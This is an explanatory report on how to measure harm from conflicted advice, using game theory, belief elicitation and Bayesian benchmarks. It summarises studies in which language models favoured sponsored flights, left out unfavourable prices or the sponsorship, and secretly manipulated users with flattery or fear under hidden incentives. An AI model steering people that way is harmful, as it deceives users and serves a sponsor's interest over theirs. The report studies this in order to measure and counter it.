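# Measuring harm to the receiver of conflicted advice: belief shifts, decision losses and transfers to the advisor

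## Conflicted advice and three ways to measure its harm

Advice is conflicted when the advisor, at least sometimes, gains most from a choice that isn't best for the listener. A broker who earns more on one fund than on another gives conflicted advice, and so does an estate agent whose fee depends on the sale going through. Economists have often studied conflicted advice through stock analysts. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) cites evidence that analysts' recommendations tend to be too optimistic and deceive some investors. It lists three suspected reasons: the analyst's bank wants business from the company under review, the bank's trading arm earns commissions when clients trade, and favourable reports keep the company's managers talking to the analyst.

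AI chatbots now face the same conflict. OpenAI has begun to run advertisements in ChatGPT, and *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examined who sees them on the free and low-cost tiers. Wu, Liu and colleagues (*Ads in AI Chatbots?*, 2026) tested how language models behave when the company deploying them has a financial interest in the answer. They set up the models as flight-booking assistants and suggested, but did not require, that the models give priority to airlines that paid the company a commission. The models chose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one at nearly twice the price. Of 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

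These experiments had no human customers, though. A customer's loss would depend on whether they believed the recommendation and acted on it. Measuring that loss requires some terms from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that affect one another.

The *advisor* (game theorists say "sender") knows the *state* of the world, for instance whether a product works, and sends a *message* about it. The *receiver*, a person or an AI agent who does not know the state, reads the message and picks an *action*. The receiver's belief about the state is called the *prior* before the message and the *posterior* afterwards. Each party's payoff depends on the action and the state. A *conflict of interest* exists when, in at least some states, the action with the highest payoff for the advisor is not the one with the highest payoff for the receiver.

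The receiver moves from a prior belief to a posterior one using Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for revising a belief given evidence. This requires knowing how likely the advisor would be to send this message in each state. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2024) calls these probabilities the advisor's signaling policy. Like most of the theory, it assumes that the receiver knows the policy, though real receivers often have only a rough idea of it.

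### Cheap talk

Much ordinary advice is what economists call cheap talk, which *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) defined as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". Sending one message rather than another has no direct effect on the advisor's payoff, and the receiver cannot check the message before acting.

Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that such talk can be useful even though the words have no direct effect on the speaker's payoff, because people act on what they hear and a listener's mistake can hurt the speaker too. In their example, a firm is hiring Sally, who knows her own ability. If an able Sally would be bored in the easy job and a less able Sally would be miserable in the hard one, it is in her interest to tell the truth, and the firm can believe her. If the hard job instead pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability, she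 will claim high ability either way, and the firm learns nothing from the claim.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what happens between those extremes. In the usual textbook version of their model the state is a number ω between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the receiver chooses a number a. The payoffs are:

Receiver: −(a − ω)²

Advisor: −(a − ω − b)²

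The receiver wants the action to match the state, while the advisor wants it to exceed the state by b, the *bias*. Both know b. Each party's loss grows with the square of the distance between the action and that party's ideal.

The advisor cannot credibly report the exact state here. Suppose b is 0.12 and the advisor sees a state of 0.30. If the receiver believes whatever number it hears, the advisor will report 0.42. If the receiver learns to subtract 0.12, the advisor will add another 0.12, and so on. Crawford and Sobel showed that vaguer reports can still be credible. They looked for *equilibria*, patterns of behavior in which neither party gains by changing course while the other carries on as before, and found that in every equilibrium the advisor in effect reports only which interval the state lies in. Farrell and Rabin's intuition is that when the language has only a few words, the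 only exaggerations available may be so large that the advisor prefers not to use them.

With b at 0.12, the most informative equilibrium has two messages, "low" for states below 0.26 and "high" for states above. The receiver answers each with the midpoint of its interval, 0.13 or 0.63. An advisor who sees exactly 0.26 would like an action of 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both answers, so it is indifferent between the messages. At any lower state it prefers "low" and truthfully sends it. Splitting the states at 0.5 would not work, because the receiver would then answer with 0.25 or 0.75. An advisor who sees 0.5 would want 0.62, which is much nearer to 0.75, so it would say "high", and so would advisors who see somewhat lower states.

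So the upper interval has to be longer, which is why messages get coarser as b grows. In *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) derives the condition for the boundary between any two neighboring intervals, which makes each interval 4b longer than the one below it. Fewer intervals therefore fit between 0 and 1 when the bias is larger. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gives the maximum number of intervals as seven when b is 0.01, four at 0.04, three at 0.08 and two at 0.12. When b is 0.25 or more, a second interval doesn't fit and talk conveys nothing.

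The receiver in this model loses precision but is not misled, because they know what range "high" covers and pick an action that is right on average. The vagueness also hurts the advisor, who never gets the upward tilt they wanted. Kartik and colleagues call the bias self-defeating in this setting. If all real receivers were like this one, conflicted advice would do harm only by being uninformative.

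### A product that may be bad

In a simple two-state example, a receiver is deciding whether to buy a product that is good with probability 0.4. The advisor knows whether it is good, and the seller pays the advisor a commission of 3 on each purchase.

| | Product is good (probability 0.4) | Product is bad (probability 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver buys | Receiver +10, advisor +3 | Receiver −10, advisor +3 |
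| Receiver does not buy | Receiver 0, advisor 0 | Receiver 0, advisor 0 |
| Advisor's message | Always "buy" | "Buy" with probability q, otherwise "don't buy" |

The number q describes the advisor's conduct, from honest at q = 0 to recommending every product at q = 1. The advisor and receiver both want a purchase when the product is good, so their interests conflict only when it is bad. Without advice, a sensible receiver would not buy, because the product is more likely to be bad than good and the possible gain and loss are equal. The advisor therefore earns its commission only if it changes the receiver's mind.

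This advisor is like the Sally who wants the hard job regardless. Wolitzky notes that when the sender always wants the same one of two actions, no equilibrium is informative. If the word "buy" produced sales, an advisor with a bad product would say it every time. Equilibrium therefore does not predict a q low enough to make the advice worth following. A q that low describes how a particular advisor behaves, and something outside the table has to restrain that advisor. A conscience or the threat of a fine could do so, and Kartik and colleagues treat both as costs of lying. For a language model, the restraint could come from training.

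### Beliefs, decisions and transfers

Advice changes what the receiver believes, the belief changes what the receiver does, and the action benefits somebody. Harm can be measured at each step. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) draws much the same distinctions. A lie concerns the message alone and is one the speaker believes to be false. Deception concerns beliefs and happens when a message leaves the receiver further from the truth than some other available message would have. Damage concerns decisions, and a bluff is a deception that benefits the sender.

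Lying and deception do not always occur together. A lie that everyone sees through deceives nobody, and an advisor cannot deceive a receiver who ignores the advice. A true statement can deceive by leaving something out. The models that Wu and colleagues tested rarely lied about the flights, but some left out prices when the comparison was unfavorable, or did not mention the sponsorship.

The belief measure starts from the *belief shift*, the receiver's belief after the advice minus the belief before it. A receiver who raises the probability that the product is good from 0.4 to 0.7 has a belief shift of 0.3. Honest advice also shifts beliefs, so the size of the shift alone is a poor measure of harm. The measure therefore compares the new belief with a *Bayesian benchmark*, the belief that Bayes' rule gives from a stated prior and a stated account of how the advisor chooses its messages. The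 difference between the two is the *belief error*. A belief error can occur without harm, since a mistaken belief that doesn't change the receiver's choice leaves the receiver no worse off.

The *decision loss* is the payoff the receiver forgoes relative to a stated comparison, such as no advice, honest advice or full information. The comparison must be stated because an advisor who lies only occasionally can leave receivers better off than with no advice but worse off than with honest advice. In any single case, the decision loss can miss bad advice, because a receiver who trusts a worthless recommendation may still get a good product by luck.

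It also depends on knowing what the receiver wanted, which a change in choices does not establish. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people pick an e-book to receive, after secretly marking a random fifth of the catalog as sponsored. With a search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. With a chatbot instructed to persuade, 61.2% did. Despite this large shift, when the researchers then offered a dollar in place of the book, people kept their books at similar rates in every condition, between 30% and 39%. In the persuasion conditions, the rate fell by only about five percentage points after people learned which books the chatbot had been promoting.

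This is probably because sponsorship was assigned at random, so the sponsored books were no worse on average than the rest. People steered as strongly toward flights at twice the price would lose money. The dollar test also misses the loss to someone who values their book at two dollars but would have valued another at five.

The *transfer* is the part of the receiver's loss that the advisor or the advisor's employer gains. If a receiver loses 10 by buying the bad product and the seller pays the advisor 3, the transfer is 3. The transfer excludes any loss that goes to someone else or that nobody gains, so advice that earns the advisor very little can still do the receiver a lot of harm.

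### Manipulation or credulity

Suppose the product was bad, the advisor said "buy", and the receiver bought it and lost 10. The measurements for this sale would be the same whether the advisor lies rarely enough that a careful receiver was right to listen, or recommends everything, so that the receiver should have known better. The harm may come from *manipulation*, meaning that the advisor chose messages to serve itself where an honest advisor would have sent others. It may also come from *credulity*, meaning that the receiver gave the message more weight than their information about the advisor justified.

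Observing more sales does not necessarily distinguish one kind of advisor from another. Suppose 40 of 100 receivers face a good product and 60 a bad one. A cunning advisor recommends every good product and half of the bad ones (q = 0.5), so it says "buy" 70 times. Receivers who know this still do well to follow its advice, because most of the products it recommends are good. If they all follow it, 30 receivers buy a bad product. A crude advisor says "buy" to all 100 (q = 1). If half the receivers ignore it and half believe it, 30 people again buy a bad product. In both cases, these buyers lose 300 in total and the advisor earns 90 from those sales. The cases differ in the messages sent, since the cunning advisor warned 30 people off, and in what the receivers had reason to believe.

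Kartik and colleagues show the same thing with a single message. In their model, an analyst addresses a market in which some investors are sophisticated and others believe what they read. The analyst inflates every report. Sophisticated investors subtract the inflation and recover the truth, while credulous investors go further than the analyst wants, so the average response is exactly what the analyst wants. Only the credulous investors are harmed, but the harm can't be attributed to credulity alone, because the analyst has a reason to inflate only if somebody will believe the report.

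Language models show a plain version of this when they act as advisors. Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight models the Crawford and Sobel game and collected nearly 40,000 messages. Unless the researchers hinted at the interval structure, the models mostly reported the state plus their own bias, ω + b, rather than sending vague messages. A statistical decoder that had learned this pattern could correct for it and estimate the true state closely, so the exaggeration gained the advisor nothing. A receiver who took the same numbers literally would choose an action that was too high by b, which is exactly the action the advisor wanted.

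The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. Kartik and colleagues point out that if all receivers decode inflated reports, there is little case for forcing banks to separate their analysts from their investment bankers, because banks would gain by doing it themselves. There is a case if some investors are credulous, since the rule protects them without harming sophisticated investors. Telling receivers about the conflict may not be enough. When Salvi and colleagues warned people that the chatbot would promote certain books and labeled those books as sponsored, 55.5% still chose one, a drop too small to be statistically significant. Receivers who change what they ask for may do better. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a replication of earlier sponsored-recommendation experiments on twelve models, found that a short added request from the user removed the bias toward sponsored products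 in every model. However, it identifies no such remedy for users when the sponsored products would harm them.

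## Measuring the receiver's beliefs before and after the advice

Researchers usually measure a belief shift by asking receivers what they believe, which economists call *belief elicitation*. The answers depend on the wording and timing of the question and on whether receivers earn anything for an accurate answer.

### What to ask

For the product that may be bad, the natural question to ask the receiver is "What is the probability that this product is good?" The experimenter can compare the answer directly with the probability from Bayes' rule. In *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, a page of practical advice for experimenters, Healy recommends asking about a single event rather than a frequency. A frequency question, such as "What share of this advisor's products are good?", is harder to answer with one number because a belief about a share is a whole distribution. Someone who thinks 30% and 80%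 are both quite likely has no clear single number to report.

When the state is a quantity, as in Crawford and Sobel's game, researchers can ask the receiver for a point estimate, but this doesn't show how uncertain the receiver is. In the earlier two-message example, a receiver who hears "high" knows only that the state lies between 0.26 and 1, but should give the same estimate, 0.63, as a receiver who knows that the state is exactly 0.63. Healy suggests dividing the range into bins and asking for the probability of each, which recovers the whole belief.

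A third option is a rating scale, such as agreement from 0 to 100 with the statement "this is a good product". A rating of 70 might mean "probably good" or "fairly good", so it can't simply be read as a probability, and Bayes' rule gives no correct rating to compare it with. Ratings can therefore show a belief shift but not a belief error. They are still the best available measure for many everyday questions, such as whether working long hours improves people's lives, because no event would settle the answer.

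### When to ask

Asking receivers for their beliefs before and after the advice shows how much each person's belief shifted. The average alone can miss these shifts. If half the receivers go from 0.4 to 0.7 and the other half go from 0.4 to 0.1, the average stays at 0.4 although everyone moved by 0.3.

The alternative is to assign people at random to receive the advice or not, and to measure everyone's beliefs only once, at the end. The control group's average then estimates what the advised group would have believed without the advice. This design cannot show individual shifts, and it usually needs more participants because differences in people's starting beliefs make the averages less precise.

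A before-and-after study needs a control group too, because people who answer the same question twice rarely give exactly the same number, even if nothing happened in between. Researchers can measure the effect of the advice as a whole by using a control group with no advisor, or the effect of the conflict of interest by using one with an honest advisor.

### How to pay

Payment gives people a reason to think about their answer and report it honestly, but an obvious payment scheme can reward exaggeration. Suppose the researcher deducts money in proportion to the distance between the report and the truth, counting a good product as 1 and a bad one as 0. Someone who thinks the product has a 0.7 chance of being good and reports 0.7 will be off by 0.42 on average. If they report 1 instead, they will be off by only 0.3 on average and lose less money.

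The *quadratic scoring rule* solves this by squaring the distance. Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, describe it with two constants, a and b. If r is the reported probability, the payments are:

Product is good: a − b(1 − r)²

Product is bad: a − br²

A receiver whose true belief is p expects to earn

p[a − b(1 − r)²] + (1 − p)[a − br²] = a − bp(1 − p) − b(r − p)²

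Only the last term depends on the report. It is zero when r equals p and lowers the average payment otherwise, so the receiver earns the most on average by reporting her true belief. With a and b both at $10, a receiver who believes the product has a 0.7 chance of being good and reports 0.7 gets $9.10 if it is good and $5.10 if it is bad, an average of $7.90. Reporting 0.5 or 0.9 would lower the average to $7.50.

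A report of 0.5 pays $7.50 whatever happens. A risk-averse person may prefer that to a gamble worth slightly more on average, so the scoring rule pulls risk-averse people's reports toward 0.5. In an advice experiment, this could look like resistance to the advisor, because a risk-averse receiver whose belief moved from 0.5 to 0.8 would report a smaller shift.

Hossain and Okui proposed the *binarized scoring rule* to remove this problem. After the truth comes out, a computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and awards a fixed prize if the squared error is smaller than that number. The chance of winning is 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)², which again is highest when r equals p. Since people either win the prize or don't, cautious and bold people alike should want the highest chance. In an experiment with 153 students in Japan, reports were closer to the true probabilities under this rule than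 under the quadratic one. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, got the same result when a different group of people faced each rule.

The binarized rule does better than the quadratic rule, but it still produces inaccurate reports. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested it on a question with a known answer. They told students the chance that a computer had picked a red urn rather than a blue one, for example eight in ten, then asked them for that chance. When the students saw exactly how each report affected their odds of winning, 41.5% of reports were wrong. When they were told only that an accurate report gave them the best odds of winning, 21.7% were wrong. The extra errors tended to be toward 50%.

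The odds for someone who believes 0.8 suggest why:

| Reported probability of red | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Moving a report from 0.8 to 0.7 lowers the overall chance of winning by one percentage point but raises it greatly in the unlucky case. Some students wrote afterwards that they had stayed near 50% because this gave them a 75% chance either way. The distortion also affected the beliefs students reported after seeing evidence, which an advice experiment needs to measure. It can change a study's conclusions too. When Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, men were more overconfident than women only when participants did not see the odds.

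Paying for accuracy may not be worthwhile. In *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026) found that the binarized rule took online participants more time and effort than simply answering, and produced larger errors. A researcher who wants to pay can promise receivers that accuracy gives them the best chance of winning and offer the details on request. When Danz and colleagues did this with 60 students, only one asked for the details. Researchers can also use the price list that Healy recommends, a series of choices between "$10 if the product is good" and "$10 with probability p%", with p rising from row to row. The row where the receiver switches to the second option shows their belief.

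A receiver who has just bought the product stands to lose money if it is bad. They may therefore understate the probability that it is good, so that the payment for their report offsets some of that loss. Hossain and Okui note that no scoring rule works when the researcher cannot observe the respondent's stake in the event. In a laboratory, the researcher sets the stake and can largely avoid the problem by choosing at random whether to pay the receiver for the purchase or for the report.

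### How the answers can mislead

Asking twice can anchor people's answers. A person who said 40 before the conversation may stay close to 40 afterwards to look consistent, which makes the advice seem weaker than it was. Researchers can check for this by skipping the first question for a random subset of participants. If people who answer only once end up further from the average starting belief, answering the first question probably reduced the shift in the others' answers.

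Participants may also try to please the experimenter. Someone who talks to an enthusiastic chatbot and then sees the same question again can guess which way the researchers expect the answer to move. *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2023) lists this among the confounds such studies must address. A shift caused by wanting to please should shrink when researchers pay for accurate answers or repeat the question in a survey that looks unrelated. If researchers tell a random half of participants which result they hope to find, the shift should be larger in that half.

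If the gap in beliefs between the advised group and the control group has narrowed a week after the advice, part of the original shift was temporary. Whether this reduces the harm depends on when the receiver decides. Someone who buys a bad product five minutes after the advice has lost the money even if their belief later returns to normal.

Finally, researchers may mistake a preference for a belief. After a charming sales pitch, a receiver may want the product more without thinking it any more likely to work. Researchers can recognize this when the receiver gives a higher answer to "How much do you like it?" but the same probability for a checkable event, such as the product breaking within a year. The higher rating then shows that the advice had an effect, but not that it misled the receiver about the product.

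### People advised by a chatbot with a hidden incentive

The largest of these problems are hard to avoid when the advice concerns ordinary life, as *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) illustrates with a study of everyday chatbot conversations. For its dataset, PUPPET, 1,035 people in the United States and Britain each chose a practical question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related statement from 0 to 100. The investing statement was that putting in more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. Participants then exchanged five to ten rounds of messages with OpenAI's GPT-4o and rated the statement again.

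The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of six versions of the chatbot. Two had a harmful hidden incentive, such as making a lonely user dependent on the chatbot. Two had a prosocial one, such as encouraging healthy ways to cope. All four had instructions to steer the user secretly and could use tactics like flattery, fear or claims that everyone else was doing it. The other two were neutral and gave balanced pros and cons. Within each pair, one version tailored its replies to the user's personality, values and background, and the other gave generic ones.

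Ratings moved by an average of just under 16 points in either direction. This figure includes people who talked to neutral assistants, and because it ignores direction, it counts every careless placement of the slider as a change of belief, so it should not be read as the effect of manipulation. The median shift was close to zero. Shen and colleagues report a standardized effect that implies an average net shift of only about three points, though some shifts should cancel out when different chatbots push in opposite directions. No group rated the statement twice without a conversation, so the study provides no measure of how much of the movement was noise.

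The direction of the shifts is better evidence of manipulation. The odds that a participant moved toward the harmful belief were about twice as high when the chatbot had a harmful incentive. Noise is an unlikely explanation because participants were randomly assigned, so it should affect every group alike. It is harder to rule out that participants wanted to please the experimenter, since they could sense which way the chatbot was pushing. They gave their ratings right after the conversation, so it is unclear whether the shifts lasted. Most of the statements were matters of opinion, so there is no Bayesian benchmark for calculating a belief error.

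Automated scores of transcripts may be a poor substitute for measuring beliefs directly, although they would be cheaper. Shen and colleagues first tried existing automated methods for detecting manipulation and deception, and almost none of the scores correlated with how far people's ratings moved. The exception was a general rating of persuasiveness, which correlated only weakly (0.14). A mild suggestion may change a reader's beliefs when a transcript full of manipulative tactics does not.

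They then gave four language models the transcript, the statement and the participant's first rating, and asked them to predict the second rating. The predicted shifts correlated with the real ones at between 0.38 and 0.46. GPT-4o did best, with an average error of 14.3 points, which is only slightly better than the error of just under 16 points from assuming that nobody would change their answer. Llama 3.1 70B did slightly worse than that assumption, at 16.6. Adding the participants' personality scores and demographics made little difference. Current models may predict better than these four older ones, but these results give no reason to replace the participants' own answers with a model's guesses.

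### Language models as receivers

When the receiver is a language model, some of these problems disappear. A researcher can copy the conversation, ask for the model's belief in the copy and let the original continue without the question, so the answer given before the advice can't anchor the one given after. The researcher loses this advantage by giving the model its own earlier belief along with the new evidence, as one study of the deception game Werewolf does.

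A model's internal activity is a second source of evidence about its beliefs. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) compared the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B with what the models stated. The models played games in which they had to infer something hidden. In the simplest, they repeatedly chose between two actions against an opponent who picked each action with a fixed probability. The others were a form of poker and The Chameleon, a party game in which one player does not know the secret word and tries to blend in.

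The researchers measured the stated belief by adding a question to the end of the game record. They measured the internal belief with a *linear probe*. They recorded the numbers inside the model just before it chose an action, found the weighted combination that best predicted the hidden fact, and tested it on games they had not used to find it. In four of five comparisons, the probe was closer to the truth than the model's stated belief. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, for which they had to use a cruder method.

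The probe's greater accuracy doesn't make it a better measure of harm. The researchers trained it on the true answers, so it extracts the most accurate information it can, whether or not the model uses that information. A model could contain enough information to show that an advisor is lying and still repeat the lie and act on it. The probe would then show almost no belief error, even though the receiver had in practice been fooled.

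Sobotka and colleagues also tested how the models revised their beliefs. Suppose one type of opponent plays action A 80% of the time and another type 40%. Each time the opponent plays A, the model should double its odds that it faces the first type, whatever those odds were before. The researchers calculated the correlation between the actual changes in the log odds and the changes that Bayes' rule requires. A value of 1 means that the model's updates are exactly proportional to the correct ones. Because this measure checks each update separately, a model can score well even if it started from a poor prior.

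The internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule better than the stated ones at first, but both got worse as the games went on. For the internal beliefs, the correlation had fallen to less than half its starting value by the tenth round of the simple game and by the third turn of the other two games. In the simple game, Llama's updates were about the right size early on and later became too small. If the same happens with advice, a model that came to trust an advisor early in a long conversation might react too little when the advice turned bad, and a test with a single message would not detect this.

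The models also did not act consistently on their beliefs. In about 95% of the simple games, they would have had a higher expected payoff if they had chosen the best action given their internal belief. The same pattern held for their stated beliefs. One cause was a bias toward whichever action was labeled A. Writing the internal belief into the prompt reduced this bias somewhat but did not reliably raise payoffs. GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model, showed almost no gap between stated belief and action in games with two actions, but the gap returned in games with three.

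A language model might therefore rate a product as probably bad and buy it anyway, perhaps only because "buy" was option A. The purchase would suggest that the advisor had persuaded the model, even though its stated belief would suggest that the advice did no harm. Researchers need to record both the stated belief and the purchase, and to randomize which letter labels each option.

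## Working out what a Bayesian receiver would have believed

A receiver hears "buy" and raises their probability that the product is good from 0.4 to 0.57. Whether this is a mistake depends on how often the advisor recommends bad products.

In the running example, 40% of products are good and the advisor recommends all of them. It also recommends a share q of the other 60%. Among the products it recommends, the share of good ones is therefore

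0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6q)

If q is 0.5, the Bayesian belief is 0.4/0.7, or 0.57, which is exactly what the receiver believed. If q is 1, the recommendation carries no information, so the Bayesian belief stays at 0.4 and the receiver's whole belief shift of 0.17 is belief error.

The calculation is often easier with odds, meaning the probability that the product is good divided by the probability that it is bad. The prior odds are 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. Bayes' rule multiplies them by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the message when the product is good divided by its probability when the product is bad. This advisor always says "buy" when the product is good and says it with probability q when the product is bad, so the ratio for "buy" is 1/q. If q is 0.5, the ratio is 2 and the posterior odds are 4/3, which is again a probability of 0.57.

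### Reading a reported belief backwards

Researchers can also run the calculation in reverse to find how much weight a receiver gave the message. Suppose q is 0.5 and the receiver reports 0.8 after hearing "buy". The receiver's odds are now 0.8/0.2 = 4, six times the prior odds, so the receiver treated the message as having a likelihood ratio of 6, when the true ratio was 2. A ratio of 6 would be correct if q were 1/6, so the receiver responded as if the advisor recommended one in six bad products rather than one in two.

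| Reported belief after "buy" | Belief error if q is 0.5 | Implied likelihood ratio | Implied q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −0.27 | 0.64 | None |
| 0.50 | −0.07 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.57 | 0 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | +0.23 | 6 | 0.17 |
| 0.95 | +0.38 | 28.5 | 0.04 |

The receiver who reports 0.3 took the recommendation as bad news. No value of q can justify that, because a "buy" from an advisor who recommends every good product can't be evidence that the product is bad. This receiver may have misunderstood the task, or may suspect the advisor of recommending bad products more often than good ones.

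The implied ratio becomes unreliable near certainty. A receiver who says 0.99 rather than 0.95 may only be rounding differently, but the implied ratio jumps from 28.5 to 148.5. The belief error is more stable there, so it makes sense to report both measures.

### Neglecting the prior or overweighting the message

The backwards reading assumes that the receiver used the correct prior. Suppose a receiver reports 0.67, which is odds of 2. They may have started from the correct prior odds of 2/3 and given the message a likelihood ratio of 3 instead of 2. Or they may have given the message the correct ratio of 2 but started from even odds, forgetting that most products are bad. Psychologists call this second mistake base-rate neglect, and it is a different error from trusting the advisor too much.

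A single report can't separate the two explanations, but a regression that the economist David Grether introduced in 1980 can. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, describe the underlying model, which raises the prior and the likelihood to separate powers, α and β. In terms of odds:

posterior odds = (prior odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β

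Taking logarithms turns this into a straight-line relationship that researchers can fit to reported beliefs:

log posterior odds = constant + α × log prior odds + β × log likelihood ratio + error

For a Bayesian, α and β are both 1 and the constant is zero. A receiver neglects the prior if α is below 1, reads too much into the message if β is above 1, and reads too little into it if β is below 1.

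The experiment has to vary both the prior and q to estimate α and β. The table shows two imaginary receivers who hear "buy" in four situations. One ignores the prior (α = 0, β = 1). The other uses the prior correctly but overweights the message (α = 1, β = 1.58).

| Prior | q | Bayesian benchmark | Ignores the prior | Overweights the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
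| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.93 |

With a prior of 0.4, a receiver who ignores the prior and one who is credulous give the same answer, and both look too trusting. When most products are good, the receiver who ignores the prior falls below the benchmark and looks too suspicious, while the credulous receiver stays above it. An experiment that used only a prior of 0.4 could therefore mistake base-rate neglect for credulity. A prior of 0.5 avoids the problem because the log of even odds is zero, so α, the weight on the log prior odds, makes no difference.

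In the worst case, the advisor recommends everything (q = 1). The likelihood ratio is then 1 and its logarithm is zero, so no value of β can explain why a receiver's belief moved. A receiver who goes from 0.4 to 0.7 after such a recommendation has treated an uninformative message as informative. Base-rate neglect can't explain this shift either, since ignoring the prior entirely would raise the belief only to 0.5. In the regression, such shifts show up mainly in the constant, so researchers should look at the q = 1 condition separately.

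Cheng and colleagues used Grether's model and several other updating rules to make language models imitate human receivers. They turned trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, into a persuasion game. In the game, the prosecution wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, while the court wants the right verdict. The advisor in this report similarly wants a sale whatever the product. They wrote the updating rule as an equation in the prompt for the model playing the court.

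Large models shifted their verdicts in the direction each rule predicts. When the most incriminating evidence came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 convicted after the first round in 55.5% of cases under Bayes' rule and 88.0% under a rule with β above 1. Small models were inconsistent, but training three of them to match the correct posteriors reduced their belief error by 26.5%, even for parameter values outside the training range.

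Simulated receivers like these are useful for checking a study before running it on people. The researcher chooses α and β, simulates the answers, and checks whether the regression recovers the chosen values. The simulations provide little evidence about how credulous real people are, because the researcher sets the receivers' credulity. Simulated receivers could also help an advisor who wants to mislead. Cheng and colleagues found that small models trained to persuade a mixture of simulated receivers moved beliefs 2.5% to 12% further than models trained only on Bayesian receivers.

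### What the receiver knows about the advisor

So far, the benchmark has used the advisor's true q. A *calibrated receiver* is an ideal receiver who knows how this particular advisor's messages relate to the state. Few real receivers know that much, and researchers also use two other benchmarks.

An *equilibrium receiver* expects the advisor to play the game-theoretic equilibrium. In the product example, "buy" carries no information in equilibrium, so this receiver's belief stays at 0.4.

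The remaining benchmark is a receiver who knows only the mix of advisors. Suppose half of all advisors are honest and the other half always say "buy", and the receiver can't tell which kind they have. A bad product then gets a recommendation half the time, just as it would from a single advisor with q at 0.5. The right belief after "buy" is therefore 0.57, even if this particular advisor always says "buy".

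| Advisor at hand, after "buy" | Calibrated receiver | Equilibrium receiver | Receiver who knows the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 0.4 | 0.57 |
| Always says "buy" | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.57 |

Credulity is relative to the receiver's own information, so the mix of advisors is the fair standard for judging it. If a receiver reports 0.8 after meeting the advisor who always says "buy", their belief is 0.4 higher than a calibrated receiver's. Of this difference, 0.17 comes from not knowing which kind of advisor they had met, which careful reasoning could not have removed, and the other 0.23 is credulity.

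The comparison with the calibrated receiver still matters because it shows how far the receiver's belief is from what the advisor's record would support. The equilibrium benchmark is mostly useful for testing theory, and it depends on the game the researcher writes down. If the game includes the honest advisors and everybody knows their share, the equilibrium belief is also 0.57. At that belief the receiver buys, so the dishonest advisors have an incentive to keep saying "buy".

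A receiver who knows the mix of advisors should also learn from experience. An honest advisor says "buy" only 40% of the time, so one "buy" lowers the probability that the advisor is honest from 0.5 to 0.29. If the same advisor recommends a second product before the receiver finds out how the first turned out, the receiver should put the probability that the second is good at only 0.48, which is too low to justify buying it, although buying the first was sensible. If the first product turns out to be bad, the receiver knows that this advisor recommends everything, and the benchmark for later recommendations drops to 0.4.

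### What participants must be told

Researchers can't treat participants as credulous for failing to use information they were never given. In *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue more generally that researchers can blame a loss on a participant's bias only if they gave the participant the information a rational agent would need to find the best decision. This includes the possible states and actions, how the researchers will score each choice, and enough about how the signals arise to work out a posterior.

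Most experiments in their review did not meet the condition. Of the 46 studies they examined of people making decisions with help from AI, 39 had a task with a right answer, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, such as relying too much on the AI. Only seven gave participants enough information in every condition of the experiment, and another three in some conditions. The studies date from 2018 to 2021, so practice may have improved since.

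In an advice experiment, meeting the condition means telling participants the prior, the payoffs and something about q. The simplest way is to state q outright, but it is more natural to show participants some of the advisor's past recommendations and how the products turned out. The benchmark must then be calculated from what participants saw. Suppose q is 0.5, but the advisor happened to recommend only three of the ten bad products a participant sees. A rational participant who initially thought every value of q equally likely would now expect the advisor to recommend about a third of bad products, so their belief after "buy" should be 0.67. Scored against a benchmark that uses the true q, this participant would look credulous by 0.10 despite making no mistake.

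Similarly, a receiver who believed 0.57 and got a bad product was unlucky rather than wrong. Hullman and colleagues therefore compare decisions with the best choice given the available information, not with what happened afterwards.

Researchers who hide the advisor's incentive from participants can still measure harm, using the calibrated receiver as the standard. To determine how much of the harm is the participants' own fault, they also need to establish what participants had reason to expect from such an advisor.

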